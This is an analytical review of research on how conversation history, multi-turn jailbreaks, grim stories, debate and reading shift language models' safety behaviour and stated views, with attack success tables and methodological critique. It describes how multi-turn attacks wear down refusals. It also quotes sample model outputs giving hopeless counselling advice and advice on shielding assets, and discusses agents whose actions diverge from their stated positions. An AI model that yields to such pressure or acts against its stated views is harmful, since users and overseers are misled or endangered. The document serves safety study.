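In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) generated 1,500 five-message conversations that each end in a forbidden request, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They tested each of seven models on both the full conversations and the last messages alone. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, last message alone | Offensive content, with history |
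|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o Mini's results for illegal activities are the clearest evidence so far that conversation history itself affects how a model answers. The final request was identical in both conditions, and the judge scored only the answer to it, so neither extra attempts nor a better-worded final request can explain the rise from 0.7% to 33.5%.

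The effect was small for Claude 3 Haiku and slightly reversed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On offensive content, the conversation history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. The offensive-content figures are also less reliable, because the researchers told their automated judge to count any answer in the requested format as a success, even though a model could follow the format without promoting the view. The researchers also chose their conversation patterns after testing several for effectiveness, so a randomly chosen conversation would probably have a smaller effect.

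Kumarappan and Mujoo propose having a safety system check the last message again without its history. This would help when an innocent-looking build-up disguises a request that is plainly harmful on its own. It would not help with the conversations in *TAF-MED*, where the follow-up is often an ordinary medical question that is dangerous to answer only because of the first message. Jamil and Schmitt think their models may have given too little weight to the user's announced plan, although their test does not identify the mechanism. A model can therefore fail by giving earlier text too much weight or too little, and discarding the history makes the second failure worse.

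The most detailed experiments on conversation history come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built a multi-turn attack on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then removed its parts one at a time. The complete attack succeeded on 94% of 100 harmful requests. When they removed the history, so that the model received each message as a new chat, success fell by about a quarter, more than when they removed any other part.

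In Li and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded roughly 70% of the time even without any history, so repeated single messages, each carefully framed, accounted for most of its success on this model. History added a substantial amount. These results only partly support their conclusion that the failures depend fundamentally on accumulated history and cannot be attributed to isolated prompts.

They also kept the final question fixed and altered the earlier turns. The model complied less often when they shuffled those turns or cut some of them out. Inserting a refusal into the history also reduced compliance, especially when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced its opening. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model's own well-behaved replies are evidence for a well-behaved character. The effect of order fits it less well, because simply multiplying likelihood ratios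 gives the same result in any order.

Measurements inside the model suggest that most of the change came at the first turn, when the attack establishes its framing, even though the attacker proceeds gradually. Li and colleagues recorded how strongly the activity in Llama's final layer pointed in a direction that previous research had associated with refusing. The value was 2.35 for a harmful request sent directly, 0.13 after the first turn of their attack, 0.08 after the second and roughly zero after the third.

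If multi-turn attacks succeed mainly because of their framing, splitting them into turns should often be unnecessary. Consistent with this, *M2S* (2025) indicates that some of these attacks are about as effective when condensed into a single prompt.

Dividing a conversation into turns also seems to matter little when the user means no harm. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks that become risky because of something earlier in the conversation. In one case, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to make a cold tomato dish on the same board, without having mentioned washing it. The study then put all of a user's messages and pictures into one request, leaving out the model's earlier replies. The share of cases handled safely rose by up to 6.5 points for some models and fell by up to 10.8 for others. For two of the strongest,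 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it changed by less than three points. No user in these conversations was trying to wear the model down, so the result shows only that spreading information over several turns has no consistent effect by itself.

### Fifty-one answers to a persistent user

All of these conversations are short. Li and colleagues allowed at most seven turns, and Jamil and Schmitt used three. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) reports results for conversations with 51 answers.

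These tests used three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Because the harmful request came first, the tests measured persistence rather than gradual escalation. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

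Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting every message after the opening one, so the model's sixth answer is at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101. For the shorter conversations, they had both sides write two alternative messages at every step and followed all the branches to depth 11, repeating this ten times. Because the branches double at each step, this is impossible for long conversations, so for those they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each combination of model and request.

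| Model and request | Safe at first answer | Safe at sixth answer (depth 11) | Safe at fifty-first answer (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

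The share of safe answers fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. Most of the decline came early, with the models losing 39 to 57 percentage points over their first six answers and only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. A test that stopped after six answers would have caught most of the decline but not shown how long it continues.

The repeated-tries calculation does not explain these figures, because each one is the share of answers at a single depth in the conversation, not the chance of at least one failure so far. If every answer were an independent try with the same odds, the sixth and the fifty-first would be as likely to be safe as the first. Either the user's messages or the way the model responded to them must have changed during the conversation.

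To find out which, Salmani and Lewis also ran the simulated user's messages through Llama Guard. Early on, many of those messages were unsafe, while most of the model's answers were safe. After depth 30 to 40, about half or more of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but a smaller share of the model's answers were safe, and that share fell further towards the end. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its answers should have become safer as the messages grew milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and the model's own concessions remain in the context window and make further compliance more likely.

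A milder message can be just as effective, however. Once a model has begun to explain something dangerous, a polite request for more detail looks harmless to a classifier but is still a request for dangerous information. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this, and they do not claim that accumulated text is the only cause. Their result does rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the user's messages became more openly harmful.

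The result also may not extend to leading commercial models, which are thought to be far larger than the largest model tested (26 billion parameters), and two requests cannot represent harmful requests in general. One automatic judge assigned all the labels, and no person checked them. Salmani and Lewis note that if such a judge reads the whole conversation, the hostile messages may affect how it labels the latest answer. This error would grow with the length of the conversation and could look like drift in the model.

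The experiment also has no condition with the history removed. Sending the late messages in a fresh chat would not be enough, because a request to continue means nothing without the text it refers to. A more useful control would keep all of the user's messages and replace the model's unsafe answers with refusals, much as Li and colleagues inserted refusals into their shorter conversations. If the next answer were safe, the model's earlier unsafe answers would be the likely cause of the decline, whereas if it were still unsafe, the user's persistence would be the more likely cause.

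## Grim stories and moral judgement: the BreakingBad experiments

In the BreakingBad experiments, published in June 2026, Yu and colleagues had models read long runs of grim stories and then answer ordinary moral questions. In nearly every test so far, someone wanted a forbidden answer and worked towards it, but these experiments involved no forbidden request.

### The argument

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that companion apps, tutoring programs and counselling services built on language models constantly receive accounts of bullying, betrayal, loneliness and unfair institutions. These accounts contain no instructions to misbehave, so a defence that looks for harmful instructions would not detect them. Someone could also supply such stories on purpose, for example at a public kiosk, but unlike in Crescendo, no forbidden request would follow.

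Yu and colleagues suspect that a model adopts some of the outlook of the text it reads, along with the facts. Such a model might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, but tell a lonely student to give up on other people. They conclude that the interaction history keeps reshaping a model's alignment, the match between its behaviour and the values its developer intended, and that a safety test made up of single questions in fresh chats cannot detect the change.

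This argument holds only if stories change a model's moral judgement, the change depends on what the stories are about, and the change also affects the advice people receive. The experiments test each of these claims in its own stage.

### A hundred homicides and a multiple-choice test

Yu and colleagues assembled 300 negative stories. A hundred describe homicides and draw on real criminal cases. The other 200 describe everyday wrongs, with fifty each on the mistreatment of vulnerable people, breaches of privacy, violence or injury, and deception. The ten models came from eight companies and ranged in size from Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion). All were well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared.

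The moral questions came from Moral Scenarios, part of the MMLU multiple-choice benchmark. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) gives an example with two one-line scenarios, in which the main character drives very fast on a racetrack and in the suburbs. The model has to decide whether the character in each scenario does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. There are four possible pairs of verdicts, so guessing would score 25%.

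Each model took the test once without stories and once with stories placed before the questions. The table shows the results for two of the models after the hundred first-person homicide stories.

| Model | Score without stories | Score after stories | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.0% | 49.2% | 10.8 points | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7% | 38.7% | 14.0 points | 27% |

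The drops in score look larger when 25%, the score expected from guessing, is taken as the baseline. GPT-4.1-mini lost about a third of its margin over that baseline, and Mistral-7B lost half. The drops look smaller in terms of accuracy on single scenarios, because a model scores only if it judges both scenarios correctly. If a model judged each scenario independently and equally well, its accuracy on a single one would be the square root of its score. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy would then have fallen from about 77% to 70%, and Mistral-7B's from 73% to 62%.

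The main result is an average drop of 12% to 31%. These figures are probably shares of the original score, not percentage points, because a model that started at Mistral-7B's 53% and lost 31 points would score 22%, worse than guessing.

Falls this large are unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be on the test. The standard version of Moral Scenarios has 895 questions, enough to put scores of 60% and 49% more than four standard errors apart. Faulty questions are not a good explanation either. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which checked the benchmark's answer keys, found only one wrong answer and three ambiguous questions in its review of Moral Scenarios. Any such faults would also affect a model's scores both with and without the stories.

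The stories about everyday wrongs also lowered scores, and the ones about violence and privacy lowered them most. GPT-4.1-mini had one of its largest drops after the stories about violence, while Mistral-7B did worse after nearly every kind of story. The score of Nvidia's Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.3, barely changed after the homicide stories. A few models scored slightly higher in some conditions.

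Yu and colleagues count those gains as interference too. They examined the answers and concluded that the models' verdicts had shifted erratically and happened to be right more often. That may be true, but if they treat lower scores as evidence of damage and higher scores as evidence of hidden damage, no change in score can count against the hypothesis. A fairer test would count how many answers changed in either direction and compare that with the number that change after a neutral text of the same length.

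Their ranking of models by "alignment" is also hard to rely on. They sorted the models into high, medium and low alignment by their scores on Moral Scenarios without stories, and reported that the middle group had the worst shifts. But the score depends on how well a model handles a two-part question as well as on its values, and a model that starts near 25% has little room to fall. The groupings are also inconsistent. Nemotron is listed as stable in one place and as sensitive to interference in another, and the table of failure patterns includes two Qwen models that are not on the list of ten.

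### Stricter or laxer

A lower score does not show whether a model's judgement became more lax or more strict. In the driving example, a lax model would excuse the driver in the suburbs and a strict one would condemn the driver on the racetrack, and the test would count either as one error.

In Yu and colleagues' breakdown, the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongs, while Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 condemned more harmless everyday behaviour. A third group, including Claude Sonnet 4, did both. The two models in the table above therefore lost accuracy for opposite reasons. The paper's title, *Bad company corrupts good morals*, describes only the increased tolerance.

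Over-strictness is still a fault, since a chatbot should not reprimand someone who asks about a harmless habit. But it differs from cynicism, and a remedy for one could worsen the other. For example, the periodic reminders of ethical principles that Yu and colleagues propose might steady GPT-4.1-mini but make Mistral-7B even stricter.

Other research on emotion suggests that models more often respond to negative text by judging more strictly. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took thousands of short descriptions of contested behaviour, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet, and gave the narrator of each a single emotion, such as "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7.

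Negative emotions lowered the average rating in five of the seven models, by as much as 1.15 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and positive emotions raised it in six. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made models more forgiving. Four human raters judged a hundred of the same situations and showed no such pattern. On average, they were slightly more lenient when the narrator felt bad.

The effect was much weaker in the two leading commercial models on the list. Negative emotion moved GPT-5.1's average by 0.24 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.17. The emotion in this study is felt by the person whose conduct the model is judging, so it could be relevant. A homicide story has no bearing on whether speeding in the suburbs is wrong, so the comparison with BreakingBad is loose. Still, the study's results give no reason to expect that grim text will generally make a model more permissive.

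### Length or content

BreakingBad mainly compares stories with no stories. It has no condition with equally long stories about neutral subjects such as gardening or train journeys, so the lower scores could come from the amount of text rather than its content.

Length alone can lower a model's accuracy, according to Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler into ordinary test problems and prevented the model from attending to it, so that only the distance between the parts of the problem changed. Mistral-7B's accuracy on a broad sample of MMLU questions fell from 53.8% by 4.7 points with 3,750 hidden tokens and by 11.8 points with 30,000. The larger drop would account for most of the 14 points Mistral-7B lost in BreakingBad. GPT-4o lost at most 2.1 points on MMLU when the filler was blank space, so length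 is a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1-mini's fall, although GPT-4o is the stronger model.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hidden filler is a poor stand-in for text because it leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions, which models never encounter in training. On MMLU, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text. It scored 53.9% with the same amount of text hidden, and only 36.0% with visible blank space. If the stories in BreakingBad came to a few thousand tokens, length would explain little of the damage. It is unclear whether this holds for much longer texts, because Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

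Meaningless text can also change behaviour that seems to reflect a model's values. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models acting as agents and found that the rate at which they refused harmful tasks shifted unpredictably as padding filled the context window. The type and position of the padding could each affect how well the agents performed. A change in refusals or moral verdicts after a long text is therefore not enough to show that the model has adopted the text's outlook.

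Two further comparisons in BreakingBad partly answer this objection. Yu and colleagues rewrote first-person stories in the third person, keeping the events the same, and the first-person versions lowered scores more. The two versions should be about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. The researchers also replaced the homicide stories with stories about the neglect or abuse of vulnerable people. Several models then did worse on questions about vulnerable people than they had after the homicide stories. Unless the replacement stories were much longer, that difference must come from their subject.

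The pattern of errors is weaker evidence. Most of the additional mistakes were on questions that were morally ambiguous or about vulnerable people, while answers about plain physical harm or dishonesty changed less. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of a structured shift in values. But a model is already least certain about ambiguous questions, so any disturbance, including length alone, would probably change those answers first.

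Even where the content of the stories matters, it may not be changing the model's values. Every question in Moral Scenarios has a main character who uses "I", "me" and "my". A first-person homicide story adds another "I", who has done something terrible. If a model sometimes confuses the two narrators, it will condemn the innocent one, and the confusion should be more common when the story resembles the question. This would explain why first-person and topic-matched stories did more damage, and why Mistral-7B became stricter.

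Liu's main experiment shows how severe such confusion can be. The same small Qwen model had to find a four-digit code that a long text assigned to a particular word. With neutral filler, it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, even in a text of 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the same word a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. These rival codes accounted for nearly all of the drop. Looking up a code is much simpler than making a moral judgement, but the failure could arise in a similar way.

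Confusion between narrators does not explain why GPT-4.1-mini became more lenient. A contrast effect might, because after a hundred homicides a small dishonesty may no longer seem "clearly" wrong. Yu and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and found that after the stories it more often excused questionable acts as practical or unavoidable. This fits their own account better than either alternative, but they don't report how often such excuses appeared.

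An experiment could separate these explanations by using grim and pleasant stories of equal length, each told in both the first and the third person. If pleasant first-person stories lowered scores as much as grim ones, the likely cause would be confusion between narrators. If only grim stories lowered scores, whether in the first or the third person, Yu and colleagues would have much stronger support. Such controls are not difficult to include. For example, in *The Power of Stories*, Großmann et al. (2025) studied whether stories about cooperation affect how much AI agents contribute to a common pool, and gave some agents nonsensical stories as a baseline.

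The experiments also provide little evidence about the "gradual" part of gradual conditioning. The stories came in one block before the questions, and the results compare only scores from before and after the block. In a real conversation, the model would also have replied to each story. Under Wolf and colleagues' theory, those replies would weaken the stories' influence while the replies stayed kind and strengthen it once they turned bleak. BreakingBad could therefore overstate or understate the stories' effect in dialogue.

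### Smaller doses, with neutral controls

No direct replication of BreakingBad seems to have appeared, but two later studies asked related questions and included the neutral conditions it lacks.

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters to act as a named person facing a choice. Alex, for example, receives €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. Just before the choice, the prompt described something good, neutral or bad that Alex had done in the past, unrelated to the money.

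Good deeds made the models more likely to choose the moral option than neutral ones did. Bad deeds had much smaller effects, often close to zero, even when the model read three in a row. The difference between a good and a bad past ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points across models. In one model, Ministral 8B, a bad past slightly increased the odds of the moral choice, as if Alex were making amends. The effect shrank in four of the eight models when a different person had done the deed, so it matters who the history is about, and this may also be true of the first-person stories in BreakingBad.

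La Cava and Tagarelli then left the text unchanged and altered the models' internal activity directly. They found a direction in that activity that distinguishes a good past from a neutral one, and pushed the activity along or against it. This changed the probability of the moral choice by up to about 17 percentage points either way, usually more than a written good deed did. The models could evidently be pushed towards worse choices, but one to three short descriptions of bad conduct rarely pushed them far. A hundred stories might push them further, but La Cava and Tagarelli did not test that many.

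In the second study, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of the answers were seriously misaligned. When the same advice appeared as sample answers in a series of questions and answers that the model had to continue, the share was about 30 percentage points higher.

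Further tests separated the effect of the harmful advice from that of an instruction to continue in the same style. On 35 questions unrelated to the advice, the documents alone produced misaligned answers at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the instruction was added. Safe documents of matching length produced no misaligned answers even with the instruction. Without it, even harmful advice placed in the assistant's own earlier turns led to misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. Harmful text therefore had almost no effect on this model unless something in the context presented it as behaviour to imitate. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect in either form.

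These results are evidence against the idea that grim reading by itself turns a current model broadly malicious. They are weaker evidence on whether such reading gradually makes a model cynical. The reading consisted of only eight short items, and an answer counted as misaligned only if an automated judge scored it below 30 out of 100, so a reply that had merely become more discouraging would have passed.

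*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a decision could influence an agent's behaviour more strongly than the persona its developer had assigned, even when the structure of the decision stayed the same. Explicit instructions to take certain actions at a set frequency did not cancel this influence. The story in that study was the setting for the decision itself, so it could be expected to affect the agent more than an unrelated homicide would. Still, the result suggests that instructions on how to behave may not outweigh the narrative in which a model is working.

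### Advice that stays within policy

In the final stage of BreakingBad, Yu and colleagues tested for the harm that prompted the argument by asking for advice in counselling, education, medicine, and financial or legal matters. They sent each request twice, once on its own and once after a set of relevant stories. For some of the conversations, they used a commercial "digital human" (an animated figure with a face and a voice), which they bought for about $245.

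In one counselling example, the stories were about students who were bullied for a long time, got no real support and gradually became isolated. Without the stories, the model advised the user to look after their emotions and talk to someone they trusted. After the stories, it told the user not to expect understanding from teachers or classmates, because most people only watch. The model also said it "may be safer to stop hoping for help" and to learn emotional detachment.

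The second answer contains no instructions for a crime, no insult and no explicit encouragement of self-harm. A filter for forbidden content would probably let it through, yet it could seriously harm an isolated teenager. The divorce example comes closer to forbidden content. In its first answer, the model recommended dividing property fairly through legal procedures. After stories about hidden assets and failed courts, it remarked that fairness exists mostly on paper and suggested ways to shield assets before negotiations began.

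Yu and colleagues describe such changes as consistent across nearly all the scenarios, but they give examples without rates. A reader cannot tell whether the discouraging reply appeared in half of the conversations or was the worst of several hundred. Finding out would require many replies to the same requests, some after grim stories and some after neutral ones, scored by raters who did not know which kind of story came before each reply.

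A change in advice is not always a mistake. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then altered a detail, for example by making the person in danger a family member instead of a stranger. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break a moral rule. In a small survey, 132 people shifted in the same direction by 8 to 12 points on average. They responded most to family ties and vivid suffering, while most models responded most to consequences.

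For Moral Scenarios this hardly matters, because the stories are irrelevant to the questions and a steady model should ignore them. In the advice scenarios the stories may be relevant. In one educational example, the model read about favouritism and corruption in the award of scholarships and then told a student that connections often count for more than merit. That could be more honest than telling the student to work on their grades if the stories described their own university, but it would be unwarranted cynicism if they were about strangers elsewhere, and the experiment does not separate the two cases. The counselling reply is harder to defend on either reading, because a bullied student whose classmates have failed them needs to keep looking for help elsewhere.

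The results from the digital human are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues report that some requests produced only mild changes in text but much darker answers through the animated figure, though they do not quantify the difference. They attribute it to the face, the voice and the continuity of the conversation. But a commercial platform may add its own instructions about the character the model should play, and those could have the same effect.

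Yu and colleagues also asked the models questions adapted from psychiatric descriptions of antisocial personality. After long first-person stories, the models' answers showed more cynicism, hostility and emotional detachment, and less empathy, sometimes even in models that still answered the benchmark questions correctly. The researchers say they are measuring a style of response, not a real personality.

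An earlier experiment produced a similar result with anxiety. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) recounts how Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a twenty-item clinical anxiety questionnaire in 2025. When the model had first read about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, its answers fell in the range that indicates high anxiety in people. Wekenborg and colleagues induced sadness and anxiety in several models, then lowered the ratings with a written mindfulness exercise. They acknowledge that the models might only have been following the expected narrative, since anxious answers are a natural continuation of a text that begins with an ambush. The same may be true of hopeless advice after stories of bullying, but a student who asks for help receives that advice whether the model is in an altered state or only continuing the story.

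## Reading and debate that change a model's stated views

The BreakingBad experiments tested whether one kind of reading changed models' answers to one set of moral questions. Seven months earlier, Geng and colleagues had tested a wider range of influences by having models argue with each other, read political books and research those books on the web. They then checked whether the models' stated opinions and actions had changed. Changes in action matter when an assistant screens applications or spends money for its user.

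### Asking the same question twice

In each test, a model first answers a question in a fresh chat. It then does a task that fills its context window with text. Finally, it answers the same question again with that text still in the window, and the researchers compare the two answers.

The researchers measured a model's views in three ways. To test its stated belief, they made it choose between two opposing statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter gun laws, without hedging. To test its degree of agreement, they asked it for a number from 0 to 100. To test its behaviour, they asked what it would do in a situation or had it complete a task with software tools, and a second model judged which side the action favoured. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint, where it could inspect a traveller's papers and had to approve or deny entry.

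In half of the experiments, the second stage was an attempt to change the model's stated views. Two models from different companies discussed a question for up to ten rounds. Either each argued its own side, or one tried to persuade the other using an assigned technique: facts, moral values, social norms, empathy or the support of respected people. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Each discussion ran three times.

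In the other half, the model only read and summarised a text of up to 80,000 words, or researched that text on the web. Seven of the texts were conservative and seven progressive, including works by Burke and Marx and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. The questions covered 51 political topics, including rent control and the death penalty.

The table gives the percentage of answers that changed sides, with stated belief first and behaviour second.

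| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
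| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 was the easiest model to persuade, and Grok 4 changed its stated views most after reading. Every model changed its stated views less after research than after reading, probably because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole chapters. The persuasion and reading columns are not directly comparable because they use different questions.

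Stated views moved early in a persuasive conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the researchers added rounds. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found a similar early effect when users escalated their pressure. Models were most likely to give way at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question set. Most of the change in stated opinions may therefore happen at the start of an argument, and "gradual" better describes the change in behaviour.

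When models read conservative texts, the shifts in their stated views generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, whereas shifts after progressive texts appeared early or not at all. This comparison used only four texts, which the researchers had picked because they produced visible changes.

### How much would have changed anyway

The published results lack the simplest control, which is to ask the same question in two fresh chats and count how often the answer changes. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change between chats when two options are about equally likely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. Several of the smaller figures in the table are in that range.

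*The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary on AIhub, cites significance tests as evidence that the shifts in models' stated views are not noise. But the per-model tests for reading compare the share of changed answers with zero, and random variation alone would put that share above zero.

Gemini's behaviour changed on 23% to 33% of tasks after reading, depending on which of the 14 texts it read, and on 18% to 32% after research. These rates hardly depended on what the model read, so the changes look like variation between runs. Grok's behaviour, by contrast, changed on 10% of tasks after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and on 70% after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*. That gap is too large to be chance, so reading did affect Grok.

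Grok's opinion ratings, on a 0-to-100 scale, also moved much more after the conservative texts (10 to 56 points on average) than after the progressive ones (about one point or less). Geng and colleagues suggest that models have more room to move towards conservatism because they start out leaning progressive. That can explain only part of the difference for Grok, since it began with the conservative answer on 41% of the questions, the highest share of any model.

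Even so, Grok changed sides on 14% to 28% of its forced choices after the progressive texts. The ratings count a move away from the model's first position as positive and a move to a stronger form of it as negative, so opposite moves may have cancelled out. Alternatively, many of the choices may have been close calls that flipped by chance.

The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the two models disagreed, so GPT-5's 54.7% does not mean that debate would change its view on half of all moral questions. This selection also tends to favor questions on which a model was already undecided, because an undecided model will sometimes disagree with the other by chance. Some of those answers would have changed without any debate if the researchers had asked the same question again in a new chat.

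### Words and actions

Geng and colleagues conclude that stated belief and behaviour are related but not interchangeable. After debate, Claude's stated views changed on 25% of questions and its behaviour on 40%, while GPT-5's stated views changed more than its behaviour. According to AIhub's summary, an agent may therefore deny that its position has changed while making different choices. If so, asking an agent about its opinions would be a poor way to check on it.

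The evidence for such a gap is weaker than it looks, because a judge must infer a political or moral position from each action. In the published border example, the model denied entry to a traveller with missing documents, and the judge recorded support for stricter immigration controls. An official who favoured open borders might have done the same under the existing rules. In a moral dilemma about an unlicensed street performance, the model could allow the show, scale it down or stop it, but the judge had only two labels. The same compromise could therefore count as a change of sides if the judge labelled it differently the second time.

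This kind of error can be large. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined agents whose actions seemed to contradict their stated conclusions 26.4% of the time. When the agents marked their decision with an explicit tag, the rate fell to 0.7%. The original method had often picked out an option the agent had mentioned in passing and rejected.

The persuasion technique made no detectable difference to behaviour either. GPT-5's and Claude's actions changed 37% to 44% of the time whichever technique the other model used, which again suggests a high background rate. But that rate cannot explain all the changes, because they became more common with more rounds.

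Better measurement of stated views would also help. A forced choice records a small shift across the midpoint as a complete reversal and misses a large shift that stays on the same side. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their other answers, especially in highly capable models.

### The masking test

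A book could change a model's answer about gun control because it contains arguments on the topic, or because 80,000 words of conservative prose shift the model's general outlook. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by removing the relevant sentences.

They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each political topic, they ranked the sentences of a text by similarity and took the top 10, 50, 100 or 200. The model then read either the text with those sentences masked or only those sentences. The test covered six texts, ten topics and two models.

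Grok's shift rate for the conservative texts was 90% without masking and between 83% and 90% with it. For the progressive texts, its rate rose from 70% to 83% with 100 sentences masked, but fell to 53% with 200. As more sentences were masked, DeepSeek's rate fell from 17% to 7% for the conservative texts and rose from 10% to 28% for the progressive texts. The researchers see no consistent effect and conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broad framing of the whole text, not from particular information about the topic.

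The samples are too small to support that conclusion. Three texts and ten topics give 30 answers for each condition, so one answer changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's apparent decline on conservative texts amounts to three answers. Grok's 90% is far above its rate for any single text on the full set of questions, so the ten topics were probably ones on which it was unusually easy to move. With a rate that close to the maximum, a modest effect of masking would be hard to see.

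The mask also left most of each book intact. An 80,000-word book with 25 words per sentence has about 3,200 sentences, so masking 200 removes about 6% of them. Similarity is also a rough guide to relevance. A sentence that lists abortion among current issues may rank above a page on the duties of the state that never uses the word. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures similarity of meaning better than deeper relevance.

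The results of the reverse condition, in which models read only the selected sentences, are harder to reconcile with their reading. They report that these sentences alone did not change views as much as the full texts did. But 50 such sentences moved Grok on 90% of the conservative cases and 70% of the progressive ones, exactly the rates for the full texts. For Grok, a short, relevant selection was therefore enough on its own, and so was the rest of the book. The simplest explanation is that a book arguing for one outlook repeats its argument on almost every page.

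The test does not rule out an effect of framing. A stronger version would mask every passage relevant to a topic, have human readers check the selection, and compare the results with those from masking the same number of random sentences. It would also include a text with the same political tone but no political argument, such as a conservative philosopher's memoir of his garden.

### When a change of view is a fault

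A shift rate counts a correction prompted by good evidence and a surrender to flattery as the same event.

It also does not show the direction of the shift. Claude often refused the borderline requests, and Geng and colleagues observe that these refusals made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift was therefore towards caution. Whether that was an improvement depends on the request. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether to answer one that asked for a guide to thank-you gifts for public officials under an imaginary law.

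Comparing persuasion techniques gives a rough test of whether a model responds to the quality of the reasons it is given, since facts should usually count for more than endorsements from respected people. Claude changed its stated view in 27.2% of cases after facts and 15.1% after endorsements. GPT-5's two rates were similar, at 72.7% and 64.4%, and DeepSeek changed its view slightly more often after endorsements. The test is rough because the persuading model supplied its own facts, which may have been wrong.

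The reading results look less like justified updating. The models' training data almost certainly included *The Prince* and *Capital*, along with much commentary on both, so the books provided little new information. Having the full text in context may still supply details that a model recalls poorly. But it is hard to see what in Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* would justify Grok changing sides on 51% of the political questions.

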